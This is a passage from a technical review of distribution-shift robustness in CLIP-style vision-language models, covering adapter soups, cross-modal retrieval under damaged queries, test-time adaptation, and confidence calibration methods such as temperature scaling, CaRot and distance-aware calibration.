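$$

The residual ratio r sets how much of the correction to apply, and r = 0 gives zero-shot CLIP. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (Roschkowski, 2025) measures how the choice of r affects accuracy on 11 datasets. With two labelled images per class, average accuracy was 69.4% when r was chosen using validation data and 65.9% when r was fixed at 0.9. With 16 images per class, fixing r at 0.9 lowered average accuracy by only 1.2 points compared with choosing it using validation data, while fixing it at 0.3 lowered accuracy by 1.9 points.

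Setting aside some of the labelled images for validation rarely solves the problem. With ten classes and four validation images per class, a single image changes the measured accuracy by 2.5 points, about as much as the differences between settings.

Soup-Adapters are less sensitive to the choice of r. Roschkowski trains several adapters with random learning rates, sizes and image distortions, then averages their corrections. The combined adapters can run as one larger adapter. With two images per class, fixing r at 0.9 instead of tuning it lowered accuracy by 2.0 points for the soup and 3.5 for a single adapter. Averaging three or four adapters gave much of the benefit.

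The soup mostly preserves robustness rather than improving it. With four images per class and a ViT-B/16, single adapters gained 1.4 points on ImageNet but lost 1.9 on ImageNet-R and 1.7 on ImageNet-A, even though the encoder stayed frozen. The soup gained 2.4 points on ImageNet and roughly halved the two losses. It averaged 59.6% on the four variants, compared with 59.5% for zero-shot CLIP with many templates. Averaging may help partly because the adapters' random errors cancel, leaving a smaller correction, but this can't fully explain the benefit because the soup also had the better trade-off between ImageNet and the variants when Roschkowski varied r.

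Test-time methods have no labels to tune with. In the 2026 benchmark, the choice of learning rate changed TPT's accuracy by up to 5.3 points and TPS's by up to 7.1, while TPT's whole gain on ImageNet-A was 4.2 points. ZERO has no learning rate, so it is the safer choice when nobody can check the results.

For few-shot learning, Wang and colleagues suggest building a validation set from images retrieved from the web, which would include some from shifted distributions. They haven't tested this, and it would work poorly for specialised tasks whose images are rare on the web.

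## Does retrieval hold up as well as classification?

Classification and retrieval use the same similarity scores, but retrieval has more ways to fail. A zero-shot ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000 prompts that an engineer wrote and can improve. A search on COCO chooses among 5,000 photographs or 25,010 captions, many of them of similar scenes, and in a real search engine the users write the queries. Distribution shift can also affect either the query or the gallery (the set of items to search). If a customer searches a shop's clean catalogue pictures with a blurry photo, only the query has shifted. If the collection consists of old engravings, the gallery has shifted too.

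### Many close candidates

The same damage to the embeddings can hurt retrieval more when there are more candidates. Suppose that each wrong candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of outscoring the right one, independently of the others. The top result is then wrong 9.5% of the time with 1,000 candidates and 39.3% of the time with 5,000. If a shift doubles that chance, the error rates rise to 18.1% and 63.2%, increases of about 9 and 24 percentage points. Real candidates are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the effect.

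Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, found that damaging a query can stop CLIP from retrieving the right item even when the query's embedding still reveals the right category. They covered the middle half of each image, or deleted half the words of each caption, and used a small trained classifier to predict the category from the embedding. Among queries that had retrieved the right item and been classified correctly before the damage, between 22% and 31% lost their correct top match but were still classified correctly.

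They attribute this to the margin, which is the similarity of the best correct candidate minus that of the best wrong one. In related tests that masked an object's surroundings, the margin shrank because similarity to the correct match fell more than similarity to the closest wrong one. The embedding probably keeps enough information to identify a dog but loses the details that distinguish one photograph of a dog on a beach from another.

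### The 2022 perturbation benchmark

In *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) built a test that several later retrieval papers reuse. They changed the Flickr30k and COCO images in 17 ways, including noise, blur, snow, compression and a change of artistic style, each at five strengths. They changed the captions in 16 ways, including typing errors, synonyms and rewriting in the passive voice. They used a language model to check that each edited caption kept its meaning, and dropped any caption that failed 100 times.

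Their score adds up Recall@1, Recall@5 and Recall@10 for both directions of search, so the maximum is 600. They measure robustness by the relative loss, which they call the MultiModal Impact score (MMI):

$$
\mathrm{MMI}=\frac{s_{\text{clean}}-s_{\text{perturbed}}}{s_{\text{clean}}}
$$

| Model and dataset | Clean | Perturbed images | MMI, images (%) | Perturbed texts | MMI, texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
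| Zero-shot CLIP, Flickr30k | 533.7 | 499.2 | 6.5 | 492.3 | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, Flickr30k | 544.3 | 499.3 | 8.3 | 512.0 | 5.9 |
| Zero-shot CLIP, COCO | 394.5 | 350.3 | 11.2 | 341.5 | 13.4 |
| Fine-tuned CLIP, COCO | 420.5 | 358.5 | 14.7 | 370.5 | 11.9 |

Fine-tuning helped much more with altered captions than with damaged images. On Flickr30k it added 10.6 points on clean data but almost nothing when the images were damaged. On COCO the gain fell from 26 points to 8. With altered captions, the gains grew to 20 points on Flickr30k and 29 on COCO. The MMI makes fine-tuned CLIP look less robust to image damage even on COCO, where it still scores higher than CLIP without fine-tuning. The ratio of OOD to ID accuracy has the same weakness.

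Qiu and colleagues conclude that image changes hurt performance more than text changes do. This was true of most models they tested, but text changes hurt zero-shot CLIP more on both datasets.

Zoom blur, which smears an image outwards from its centre, did the most damage across models, although changing the artistic style was slightly worse for zero-shot CLIP on Flickr30k. Among the text changes, typing errors did the most damage. Errors from hitting neighbouring keys lowered zero-shot CLIP's COCO score from 394.5 to 285.5, while rewriting captions in the active voice lowered it by only 1 point.

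The benchmark's changes are all synthetic, so it is a weak guide to retrieval under natural shifts. Its combined score also mixes two situations, because a damaged image is the query in image-to-text retrieval and part of the gallery in text-to-image retrieval.

### Newer tests with a fixed gallery

Mao and colleagues reran these perturbations with CLIP ViT-B/32, changing only the queries and not the gallery. On COCO, Recall@1 fell by about a third in both directions, from 50.1% to 33.3% for finding a caption from an image and from 30.5% to 20.2% for finding an image from a caption. Removing content did more harm than the average perturbation. Recall@1 fell to 15.0% for image queries with the middle half covered, and to 9.6% for caption queries with half the words deleted.

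*SnapBench* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on a mobile phone task in which a user photographs something and asks a short question, such as "What kind of plant is this?" The benchmark has 1,145 queries and 9,085 gallery items, each item a picture with a caption. CLIP compares photo with photo and question with caption, then averages the two similarities.

The mildest level of image damage lowered Recall@1 by an average of 0.8 points across damage types, the middle level by 3.8 and the strongest by 11.2. For some types, such as cropping and low light, almost all of the drop came at the strongest level, so averaging over levels understates how much the strongest damage hurts retrieval.

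Accuracy on clean query photos was a poor predictor of accuracy on damaged ones. SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, scored 67.0% on clean queries and 41.7% after the strongest cropping and downscaling. GME-2B, an embedding model built on a multimodal language model, scored lower on clean queries, at 61.8%, but higher on damaged ones, at 53.2%. The original CLIP ViT-L/14 fell from 49.5% to 30.7%.

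Testing photos and questions separately can also miss failures. Across six combinations of photo damage and text errors, CLIP lost an average of 26.6 points when both occurred together, while its separate losses added up to 5.3. Across all 16 models, the average combined loss was 13.6 points, compared with 6.0 from adding the separate losses. The effect is not general, since two models account for more than half of that excess and five lost less than the sum of their separate losses.

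### Spelling and wording

A classifier's prompts can be tested carefully before use, but people can type anything into a search engine. In *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, Tran and Rossetto (2025) measured how much everyday edits to a query change the results. They ran 190 queries from a video-search competition against about a million video frames, using seven CLIP-style models. For each edit, they measured the overlap between the rankings before and after, giving most weight to the top results, and defined instability as 1 minus this overlap.

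Even adding a full stop to the end of a query changed the results, but paraphrasing the query, using synonyms or reducing it to keywords changed them much more. Shuffling the keywords had less effect than removing the other words, which suggests that the models largely ignore word order.

Larger edits also move the text embedding further, so Tran and Rossetto defined a second measure, brittleness, which divides instability by that movement:

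$$
B=\log\frac{\text{instability}\times\text{average distance between different queries}}{\text{distance between the original and the edited query}}
$$

By this measure, changes in punctuation and capitalization were the worst, because they moved the embedding very little but still reordered the results. Some reordering is unavoidable with a million frames, since neighbouring results can have nearly equal similarities. Neither measure uses relevance labels, so a high value may mean only that one good frame replaced another.

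Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, did measure whether the results were correct. Changing a single character, chosen to do as much harm as possible, cut the Recall@1 of a CLIP ViT-L/14 on COCO by about a quarter. An ordinary typing error should usually do less harm. They then fine-tuned the text encoder to give misspelled and correct sentences similar embeddings, and paired it with an image encoder trained in a similar way. This reduced the loss to about 7%, and performance on clean queries barely dropped. A larger model with such a text encoder was also among the most stable in Tran and Rossetto's tests, though it remained sensitive to paraphrases.

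### Correcting shifted queries during use

Li, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Adaptation for Cross-Modal Retrieval with Query Shift*, studied how embeddings change when only the queries shift. They report that the query embeddings bunch together, which makes different queries harder to tell apart, and move away from the gallery embeddings. Their method, TCR, tries to reverse both changes while the system is running, without labels.

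Test-time methods for classification transfer badly to search. Most of them make the model more confident in its current best answer, and with thousands of candidates that answer is more often wrong. TCR therefore works on a batch of 64 queries in four steps:

1. It finds the most similar gallery item for each query and uses only these items as the possible answers for the batch.
2. It selects the 30% of query–item pairs that look most like normal data, meaning that the two embeddings lie close together and far from the centres of their groups. From these pairs it estimates how far apart queries and gallery items should be.
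3. It computes a loss that falls when the queries spread out, when their distance from the gallery approaches the estimate, and when the more confident predictions become more confident still.
4. It updates only the normalisation layers of the query encoder, so the stored gallery embeddings remain valid.

Let $q_i$ be the embedding of query i, $\bar q$ the average of the B queries in the batch, Δ the distance between the centres of the queries and their selected items, and Δ₀ the estimate from step 2. The first two parts of the loss are then

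$$
L_{\text{spread}}=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\exp\big(-\lVert q_i-\bar q\rVert/10\big),\qquad L_{\text{gap}}=(\Delta-\Delta_0)^2
$$

The third part is the average entropy of the predictions, with more weight on confident ones. It leaves out predictions with higher entropy than any of the selected pairs.

A short calculation suggests why spreading the queries helps. Suppose every query moves away from the average by a factor λ greater than 1, so that q becomes q′ = q̄ + λ(q − q̄). Its similarity to a gallery item g is then

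$$
q'\cdot g=\lambda\Big[q\cdot g-\Big(1-\frac{1}{\lambda}\Big)\,\bar q\cdot g\Big]
$$

up to a rescaling that doesn't affect the ranking. The second term lowers the score of any item that resembles the average query, so an item that matches everything fairly well loses ground to one that matches this query in particular. Li and colleagues tried this spreading by hand, and retrieval improved.

The main tests of TCR used BLIP, a relative of CLIP that also learns to write captions. After fine-tuning on COCO, the smaller BLIP model found the right caption for 45.0% of images, averaged over 16 kinds of damage at the highest severity. TCR raised this to 59.1%, compared with 49.3% for the best earlier method. Under zoom blur, TCR raised the score from 8.4% to 32.2%. With altered text queries, the score rose only from 40.9% to 42.3%. For zero-shot CLIP on undamaged datasets, the average gain was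 1.8 points.

The rerun by Mao and colleagues is a separate check on CLIP. The table shows Recall@1 on COCO in percent, and the scores for damaged queries are averages over all perturbations.

| Method | Text from image, clean | Text from image, damaged | Image from text, clean | Image from text, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen CLIP | 50.1 | 33.3 | 30.5 | 20.2 |
| TCR | 49.6 | 39.9 | 34.3 | 23.2 |
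| RVSE | 51.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 25.8 |
| SPARC | 54.6 | 45.1 | 38.8 | 28.4 |

TCR gained 6.6 points on damaged images and lost half a point on clean ones, so it seems to offset some of the effect of the damage. On text queries, it gained slightly more on clean captions than on damaged ones, so that gain looks like a general improvement rather than a correction for damage.

The other two methods need training in advance. RVSE trains on altered images and captions, and it beat TCR here. But with half of each Flickr30k image covered, it scored 30.3%, below frozen CLIP's 36.7%. SPARC keeps the encoders frozen and learns a small correction to the query embedding, with a penalty for shrinking any margin that was already positive. It improved results on covered images, but its training included incomplete queries.

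### Hubs

Some gallery items, called "hubs", appear among the top results for far more queries than they should. *Robust Test-time Video-Text Retrieval* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested CLIP-based models on videos with 12 kinds of damage and found that damaged queries make hubs more dominant. TCR only partly reduced the problem.

The HAT-VTR method extends TCR with a memory of similarity scores from recent queries. It lowers an item's score for the current query if the item fits other recent queries better. Under the strongest damage on MSRVTT, a set of short captioned videos, average video-to-text Recall@1 was 17.0% without adaptation, 21.4% with TCR and 26.2% with HAT-VTR.

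TCR was less reliable on ActivityNet, which pairs longer videos with paragraphs. Its average gain was only 0.4 points, and on heavily compressed videos it lowered Recall@1 from 33.5% to 18.2%. This may be because Zhang and colleagues used batches of 16 queries instead of 64, so TCR would have estimated the normal distance between queries and gallery from only about five pairs.

HAT-VTR also raised zero-shot CLIP's score on undamaged MSRVTT videos from 26.5% to 35.4%, so hubs are a problem even without corruption. Its advantage may be smaller in a real search engine, because many users may want the same item. Demoting popular items is safe on benchmarks, which usually spread the correct answers evenly over the gallery. Adaptation raised the time per query from about 2 to 32 milliseconds. *Toward Robust and Harmonious Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval* (2025) proposes another test-time method,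 REST, for streams of more diverse queries.

### Unseen styles and classes

Sketches and paintings are a more natural kind of query shift. Chen, Fang and Xue, in *Multi-Modal Interactive Agent Layer for Few-Shot Universal Cross-Domain Retrieval and Beyond*, used pictures in other styles to search for photographs in DomainNet. They trained on two images per class in each of several styles, then tested on a style and classes absent from training. A retrieved photograph counts as correct if it shows the same class as the query.

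Their method, MAIL, rescales and shifts the outputs of CLIP's frozen layers and links the changes in the two encoders. After training, these changes merge into the original weights. The table gives mean average precision over the first 200 results, which is higher when more of the top results are correct.

| Style of the query | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | MAIL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sketch | 42.2 | 65.8 |
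| Quickdraw doodle | 7.4 | 29.4 |
| Painting | 61.7 | 76.1 |
| Infographic | 50.1 | 60.1 |
| Clip art | 60.4 | 78.9 |
| Average | 44.4 | 62.1 |

Most of the gain doesn't depend on MAIL's design, since training only CLIP's existing bias terms reached 59.1%. Both scores were close to the 60.5% reached by ProS, an earlier method that used about 140 times as many training images. Doodles were again by far the hardest style. Adding photographs of the training classes to the gallery lowered MAIL's average to 56.1%, another sign that extra candidates make search harder.

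The gain of almost 18 points is much larger than the gains few-shot methods achieve in classification. MAIL raised average accuracy on four ImageNet variants by only 3.5 points, with 16 images per class. The training data probably explains part of the difference, because the retrieval model was trained on several styles and the classifier only on photographs. CLIP's original training also never compared images directly with each other, so the embeddings of a sketch and a photograph of the same animal may be farther from each other than from the embedding of the animal's name. Few-shot training across styles can correct this.

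### Correct answers marked wrong

The COCO figures above understate how well the models search, because only one image per caption counts as correct. *Evaluating Text-to-Image Matching using Binary Image Selection (BISON)* (2019) concluded that such retrieval scores are very unreliable. For *ECCV Caption* (2022), people checked matches that models had proposed and found 8.5 times as many correct images for the captions as COCO lists, and 3.6 times as many correct captions for the images.

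Raters in *Learning Visual Composition through Improved Semantic Guidance* accepted about 70% of the images that had been counted as failures. At that rate, a model with a Recall@1 of 60% would return a suitable image 88% of the time. *EFSA* (2024), a paper on a few-shot method for text-to-image search, argues that the problem isn't widespread because its method consistently raised Recall@1. But a better model can raise Recall@1 even when many of its remaining "errors" are acceptable, so the improvement is weak evidence against the human checks.

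Missing labels also affect the measured loss under shift. If a typo in the query causes a suitable but unlabelled beach photograph to replace the labelled one at the top, Recall@1 counts a failure that the user wouldn't notice. *ECCV Caption* recommends mAP@R instead. For a query with R correct items, this score depends on how many of the first R results are correct and how highly they are ranked.

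Missing labels do not fully explain the losses, however. For *SnapBench*, annotators judged about 34,000 query-candidate pairs and found an average of 4.8 correct items per query. Strong image damage still lowered Recall@1 by 11 points. Repeating the COCO perturbation tests with the labels from *ECCV Caption* would show how much of the recorded loss a user would notice.

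## Do confidence scores stay reliable under shift?

Accuracy and Recall@k depend only on how the candidates rank, but many applications also use the model's confidence. For example, a wildlife project might accept every label with at least 90% confidence and send the other photographs to a person. The project can rely on this rule only if labels with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy is calibrated. Accuracy usually falls under distribution shift, so a calibrated model stays calibrated only if its confidence falls by the same amount. Pre-trained CLIP stays fairly well calibrated, sometimes after a simple correction, but fine-tuned models often remain too confident.

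### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its chosen class. It then compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions. For n predictions in M bins,

$$
\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|
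$$

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose a model makes 60 predictions at 90% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 40 at 60% confidence, of which 55% are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8%.

A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful confidence scores. The model in the example is right on 70 of its 100 predictions. If it gave all of them 70% confidence, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help anyone decide which labels to check. Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin. If a bin holds equal numbers of photographs and sketches, all at 85% confidence, and the model is right on 95% of the photographs and 75% of the sketches, the bin's gap is zero.

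The absolute value doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. This matters in the wildlife project, where overconfidence lets wrong labels through and underconfidence only creates extra checking. Small test sets also produce gaps by chance. With 25 predictions in a bin at 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 6 percentage points. Some papers use bins of equal width and others use bins with equal numbers of predictions, so small differences between their results mean little.

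### Temperature scaling

The most common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the class scores z by one number T before converting them to probabilities:

$$
p_c=\frac{\exp(z_c/T)}{\sum_k \exp(z_k/T)}
$$

Setting T above 1 lowers confidence, and setting it below 1 raises it. The order of the classes doesn't change, so accuracy stays the same. CLIP's scores are cosine similarities already divided by its learned temperature of about 0.01. For the dog photograph with scores of 28, 25 and 22, setting T = 2 lowers the probability of "dog" from 95% to 79%. Engineers choose T on a small labelled calibration set, usually by maximising the average log-probability of the correct labels.

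A single temperature T can't correct calibration errors that differ between groups of images. Suppose a two-class model is 90% confident on both photographs and sketches, but is right on 80% of the photographs and 55% of the sketches. Setting T to about 1.6 lowers its confidence to 80%, which is correct for the photographs but still 25 points too high for the sketches. The sketches would need a T of about 11. If the model were underconfident on a third group, the T that fixed the photographs would increase the calibration error on that group by lowering the model's confidence further.

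### Zero-shot CLIP

Earlier research reported that CLIP was better calibrated than other image classifiers. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) tested this on 84 zero-shot CLIP models, 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other ImageNet models. It found that the earlier result came mainly from models trained on OpenAI's data. CLIP models trained on an 80-million-pair subset of LAION were much worse calibrated than standard classifiers. The source and amount of training data affected calibration most, and models with similar accuracy could have quite different expected calibration errors (ECEs).

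The table shows some of their results for B-sized models, averaged over several test sets. They fitted each temperature on half of ImageNet's validation set.

| Model | ECE before temperature scaling (%) | ECE after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 6 | 6 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-400M | 13 | 5 |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 13 | 5 |
| CLIP trained on MetaCLIP-400M | 9 | 8 |
| CLIP trained on DFN-2B | 12 | 7 |
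| SigLIP | 8 | 5 |

Scaling with a single temperature removed the LAION models' whole calibration disadvantage, so their main fault was that all their scores were on the wrong scale. Careful filtering of the training data made the DFN model 6 points more accurate than the one trained on LAION-2B, but no better calibrated after scaling. Prompts written by language models also tended to raise accuracy without lowering ECE. Temperature scaling doesn't fix the calibration of every model. It lowered ECE only from 21% to 17% for ViTamin-L, a CLIP-style model with a different image encoder that was the most accurate of the large models in one comparison.

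Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision-Language Models*, examined how well a temperature fitted on one dataset calibrates models on others. Temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of 35 vision-language models to 5%, while the average for models trained on ImageNet labels rose to 15%. A temperature fitted on CIFAR-10, which has tiny photographs in ten classes, also greatly reduced the vision-language models' ECE on renditions and sketches of ImageNet classes.

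The correction needs very little data. With 40 to 50 random images, the ECE was already close to its value with the full calibration set, even though most of ImageNet's classes had no image in the sample. This is plausible because the correction fits only one number.

Generated images also work for fitting the temperatures. The team had a language model describe each class and an image generator draw one picture per class. With temperatures fitted on these pictures, the average ECE on four groups of classes from ImageNet-Sketch fell from 17% to 7%. ECE remained higher for one group of animals, where it fell from 22% to 12%.

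This transfer probably occurs because a zero-shot model has not been fitted to any of the datasets, so the error in the scale of its scores is similar on ordinary photographs and on the other datasets. After fine-tuning, the error is no longer similar across datasets.

### After fine-tuning

In the holistic evaluation by Tu and colleagues, fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised both accuracy and calibration error on every test set. Temperature scaling largely corrected the calibration of models trained with LP-FT or WiSE-FT, but FLYP models remained overconfident.

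The training loss is one cause, because a model that already classifies nearly all the training images correctly can still lower the loss by becoming more confident. This may do little harm on familiar photographs, because most answers are right, but the model can be just as confident about sketches that it gets wrong.

*Towards Calibrated Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Oh, Lim and colleagues, 2023) measures the loss of calibration and proposes a remedy called CaRot. The table shows its results, in percent, for a CLIP ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet. The shifted figures are averages over the five usual ImageNet variants, and the last column uses a temperature fitted on ImageNet.

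| Method | ImageNet accuracy | Shifted accuracy | ImageNet ECE | Shifted ECE | Shifted ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 7.4 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.5 | 57.5 | 8.8 | 21.9 | 12.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning with weight averaging | 82.0 | 62.4 | 7.1 | 12.1 | – |
| LP-FT | 82.5 | 59.9 | 5.1 | 14.7 | 9.8 |
| FLYP | 82.7 | 59.4 | 6.4 | 18.4 | 12.2 |
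| Lipsum-FT | 83.3 | 61.0 | 3.8 | 9.1 | 10.0 |
| CaRot | 83.1 | 62.6 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 9.3 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the shifted sets by less than a point but tripled the expected calibration error (ECE). On ImageNet-A, the ECE reached 30%.

After temperature scaling, every fine-tuned model had an ECE between 3.8% and 4.6% on ImageNet, but between 9% and 13% on the shifted sets. Under shift, the scaling made the two best-calibrated methods less well calibrated. Calibrating a fine-tuned model on ordinary validation images therefore gives good results that don't carry over to unfamiliar ones. Weight averaging, the easiest method for protecting accuracy, also nearly halved plain fine-tuning's ECE under shift.

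### The CaRot bound

CaRot comes from a theorem that limits a model's OOD errors using quantities measured mostly on ID data. The theorem covers a classifier h that estimates the probability of one of two classes. Let ε(h) be the average squared difference between its estimate and that of an ideal calibrated predictor. With high probability,

$$
\varepsilon_{\mathrm{OOD}}(h)\le\hat\varepsilon_{\mathrm{ID}}(h)+\frac{d}{\sigma_{\min}(\tilde\Sigma_{\mathrm{ID}})}+\Delta+\text{a sampling term}
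$$

The first term on the right is the calibration error measured on ID data. In the second, d is the number of features in the embedding, and σ_min is the smallest singular value of their covariance matrix after each feature is rescaled to a variance of 1. σ_min is close to zero when one feature is nearly a linear combination of the others. Δ is the lowest total error that any single classifier of the same type could reach on both datasets. The sampling term shrinks as the number of ID examples grows.

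The same right-hand side also limits the classification error. Let y be the true label, 0 or 1, and let c be the actual frequency of label 1 among inputs that get the same estimate. Then

$$
\mathbb{E}[(h-y)^2]\le\mathbb{E}[(h-c)^2]+1-\mathbb{E}[c^2]
$$

so the squared error in predicting labels is at most the calibration error plus a term that is small when inputs with label 1 are common and easy to separate from the rest. The theorem therefore suggests a way to improve OOD accuracy and calibration together: keep the model calibrated on ID data and keep its features diverse.

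However, the bound is too loose to give a useful numerical guarantee. The singular values of the rescaled covariance matrix average 1, so the smallest can't exceed 1, and the second term is at least d. For a CLIP ViT-B/16, d is 512, while the error being bounded can't exceed 1. The proof also assumes that every feature has the same distribution on ID and OOD data and that every pair of features is jointly Gaussian. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the bound looks loose and rely on experiments to support it. They trained 111 small networks on synthetic data and found that the two main terms, combined, correlated strongly with OOD errors.

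### What CaRot changes in training

CaRot starts from FLYP's contrastive loss and adds one penalty for each of the two main terms:

$$
L=L_{\text{contrastive}}+0.2\,\lVert W^{\top}W-I\rVert_F^2+1.5\,L_{\text{distil}}
$$

W is the last matrix in the image encoder and produces the final embedding. The first penalty pushes W's columns to be orthogonal, which makes the features less redundant. The second penalizes differences between the model's probabilities for the images and texts in a batch and those of a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights are a slowly updated moving average of the model's own. A training label assigns 100% to the right text, but the teacher might assign 85% to "dog" and 10% to "wolf". Matching the teacher discourages the model from becoming certain about ambiguous images.

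CaRot's ECE under shift was 7.9%, close to zero-shot CLIP's 7.4%, and CaRot was much more accurate on ImageNet. On the larger ViT-L/14, the two ECEs were 7.4% and 7.1%. CaRot did worse with a ResNet-50, where its ECE was 17.1% against zero-shot CLIP's 9.6%, and its accuracy under shift only matched FLYP's. Its main advantage is calibration, since FLYP with weight averaging was slightly more accurate under shift (63.4%) but had an ECE of 15.3%.

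Most of CaRot's calibration improvement under shift comes from the teacher. Adding only the teacher to the contrastive loss lowered the shifted ECE from 18.4% to 7.7%, while adding only the orthogonality penalty lowered it to 18.0%. Using both gave 7.9%. Adding the penalty on top of the teacher raised shifted accuracy by about 0.3 points but barely changed calibration, so CaRot's good calibration is weak evidence for the part of the theorem about singular values.

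The teacher's effect doesn't follow the theorem closely either. When Oh and colleagues doubled the weight on the teacher from 1.0 to 2.0, ECE on ImageNet rose from 3.9% to 6.3%, but ECE under shift fell from 10.0% to 7.8%. Based on the bound, we would expect worse ID calibration to make OOD calibration worse. A simpler explanation is that a stronger teacher lowers confidence everywhere, which makes the model underconfident on ImageNet but reduces its overconfidence on shifted data. If so, choosing the setting with the lowest ImageNet ECE would make confidence scores somewhat less reliable under shift.

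### Prompt tuning and new classes

Prompt tuning leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged, and Tu and colleagues found that models tuned with one such method, CoOp, stayed well calibrated on ImageNet's own classes. Confidence scores are less reliable for classes absent from the tuning data. Researchers test this by tuning the prompt on half of each dataset's classes, called the base classes, and keeping the other half, the new classes, only for testing.

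*Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues, 2026) reports an average ECE of 4.43% for zero-shot CLIP on the new classes of eleven datasets, or 4.65% on the ten other than ImageNet. On those ten datasets, *M-PFT* (Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues, 2026) reports 12.63% for CoOp and 9.03% for ProDA, which learns a distribution of prompts. Two other teams measured 12.45% and 13.84% for CoOp on all eleven datasets, so the CoOp figure is well supported. The ProDA figure is less certain because one of those teams measured only 4.27%, in *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

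ECE also varies widely among the datasets behind these averages. In the tests by Sharifdeen and colleagues, CoOp's ECE on new classes was 1.7% for cat and dog breeds, lower than zero-shot CLIP's, but 30.4% for aircraft types. Accuracy on the aircraft had fallen from 35.9% to 24.8%, but that drop accounts for only part of the increase in ECE.

CoOp tends to make the model underconfident on base classes and overconfident on new ones, so no single temperature can correct both. Wang and colleagues showed this by fitting one temperature on the base classes and another on the new ones. The table gives a CoOp-tuned model's average ECE over eleven datasets.

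| Correction | Base classes (%) | New classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 13.84 |
| Temperature fitted on base classes | 2.57 | 12.95 |
| Temperature fitted on new classes | 13.05 | 7.56 |
| Distance-aware calibration | 2.95 | 7.00 |

The binning method matters little here. With bins that adapt to hold equal numbers of predictions, the uncorrected error on new classes was 13.76%.

CLIP's low temperature helps explain how a tuned prompt can make confidence scores much less reliable. CLIP divides similarities by about 0.01, so a small shift in a class's text embedding that raises its similarity to an image by 0.03 adds 3 to the class's logit and multiplies its odds by about twenty.

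Wang and colleagues found that after tuning with CoOp, the text embeddings of new classes lay apart from those of the base classes, and the model tended to be more overconfident about classes that were farther away.

### Correcting confidence by distance

Wang and colleagues turned this pattern into a correction called distance-aware calibration (DAC). For each new class, it measures the average distance D from the class's text embedding to the five nearest base-class embeddings, once with the original prompt and once with the tuned one. It then multiplies all the scores for an image by a factor that depends on the predicted class c:

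$$
\gamma(c)=\frac{\exp(-D_{\text{tuned}}(c))}{\exp(-D_{\text{original}}(c))}
$$

If tuning increases the distance from 0.6 to 0.9, γ is 0.74. Applying this to the scores of 28, 25 and 22 from the earlier example lowers the top probability from 95% to 89%. Base classes keep γ = 1. The method needs only the names of the new classes, not images of them.

DAC roughly halved CoOp's ECE on new classes. It helped most at high confidence, where errors are most dangerous. For predictions made with about 90% confidence on a texture dataset, the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 41.6 points before the correction and 11.4 after. The gain was smaller for FLYP, which changes both encoders, with ECE on new classes falling from 13.3% to 10.4%.

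The correction assumes that greater distance means overconfidence, which doesn't hold for every method. KgCoOp is a variant of CoOp that keeps the tuned text embeddings near the originals. Applying DAC to it made almost no difference in Wang and colleagues' tests and raised the ECE from 3.9% to 4.6% in Ahamed and colleagues' tests.

### Penalties during tuning

Two methods from 2026 try to prevent the problem during tuning. The first, from Sharifdeen and colleagues in February, adds two penalties to the usual classification loss. Let m be the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the tuned class embeddings, with μ₀ and Σ₀ for the originals. The penalties are

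$$
L_{\text{margin}}=-\alpha\,\bar m+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(m),\qquad L_{\text{moment}}=\lVert\mu-\mu_0\rVert^2+\lVert\Sigma-\Sigma_0\rVert_F^2
$$

where α and β set the strength of each part. The first penalty encourages large, consistent margins, which counters underconfidence on base classes. By itself it can make errors on new classes more confident, since it widens margins in general. The second keeps the overall position and spread of the class embeddings as they were, while leaving individual classes free to move. Together the penalties lowered CoOp's ECE from 12.45% to 4.79% on new classes and from 6.35% to 2.93% on base classes. Ordinary temperature scaling did as well on the base classes (2.96%), so the real benefit is on the new ones.

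M-PFT, from Ahamed and colleagues in October, works with angles. Let θⱼₖ be the angle between the tuned embeddings of classes j and k, and θⱼ the angle between class j's tuned and original embeddings. For N classes, the penalties are

$$
L_{\text{separate}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\max_{k\ne j}\cos\theta_{jk},\qquad L_{\text{anchor}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\theta_j^2
$$

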